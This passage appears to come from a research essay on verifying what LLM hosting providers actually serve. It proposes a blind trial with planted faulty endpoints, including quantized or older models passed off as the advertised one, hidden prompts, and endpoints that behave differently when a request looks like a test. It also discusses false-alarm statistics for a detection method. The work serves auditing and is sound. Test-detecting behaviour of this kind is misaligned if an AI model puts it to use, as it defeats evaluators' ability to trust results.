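So far, each team has mostly tested its own method on cases it chose, and has reported that the method beat older ones. An independent trial with planted faults, like the one suggested earlier for companies' own tests, would be more convincing. A research group could run it without any host's permission by renting servers and running open-weight models on them. Some endpoints would serve the model as described, but with different system prompts, penalties and chips. Others would serve a 4-bit copy sold as 16-bit, or use the previous release for a tenth of the answers. A few would give special treatment to any request that looked like a test. The testers would get only each endpoint's address and a description of what it supposedly served.

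The trial would need many honest endpoints. KBF raised no false alarms in 44 checks under standard settings, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 6.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 checks of honest endpoints without a false alarm. The testers should also have to name the cause they suspect each time they flag an endpoint, since a customer would respond very differently to a hidden prompt than to a fake model.

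Such a trial can't show how common real substitution is. Learning that would require looking inside hosts that have failed a test. A flagged host could let an auditor recompute a sample of its answers or inspect its routing records. Microsoft similarly explained and fixed Azure's low gpt-oss score in 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a check on the seven endpoints that failed KBF or the nine resellers that Wu and colleagues flagged.
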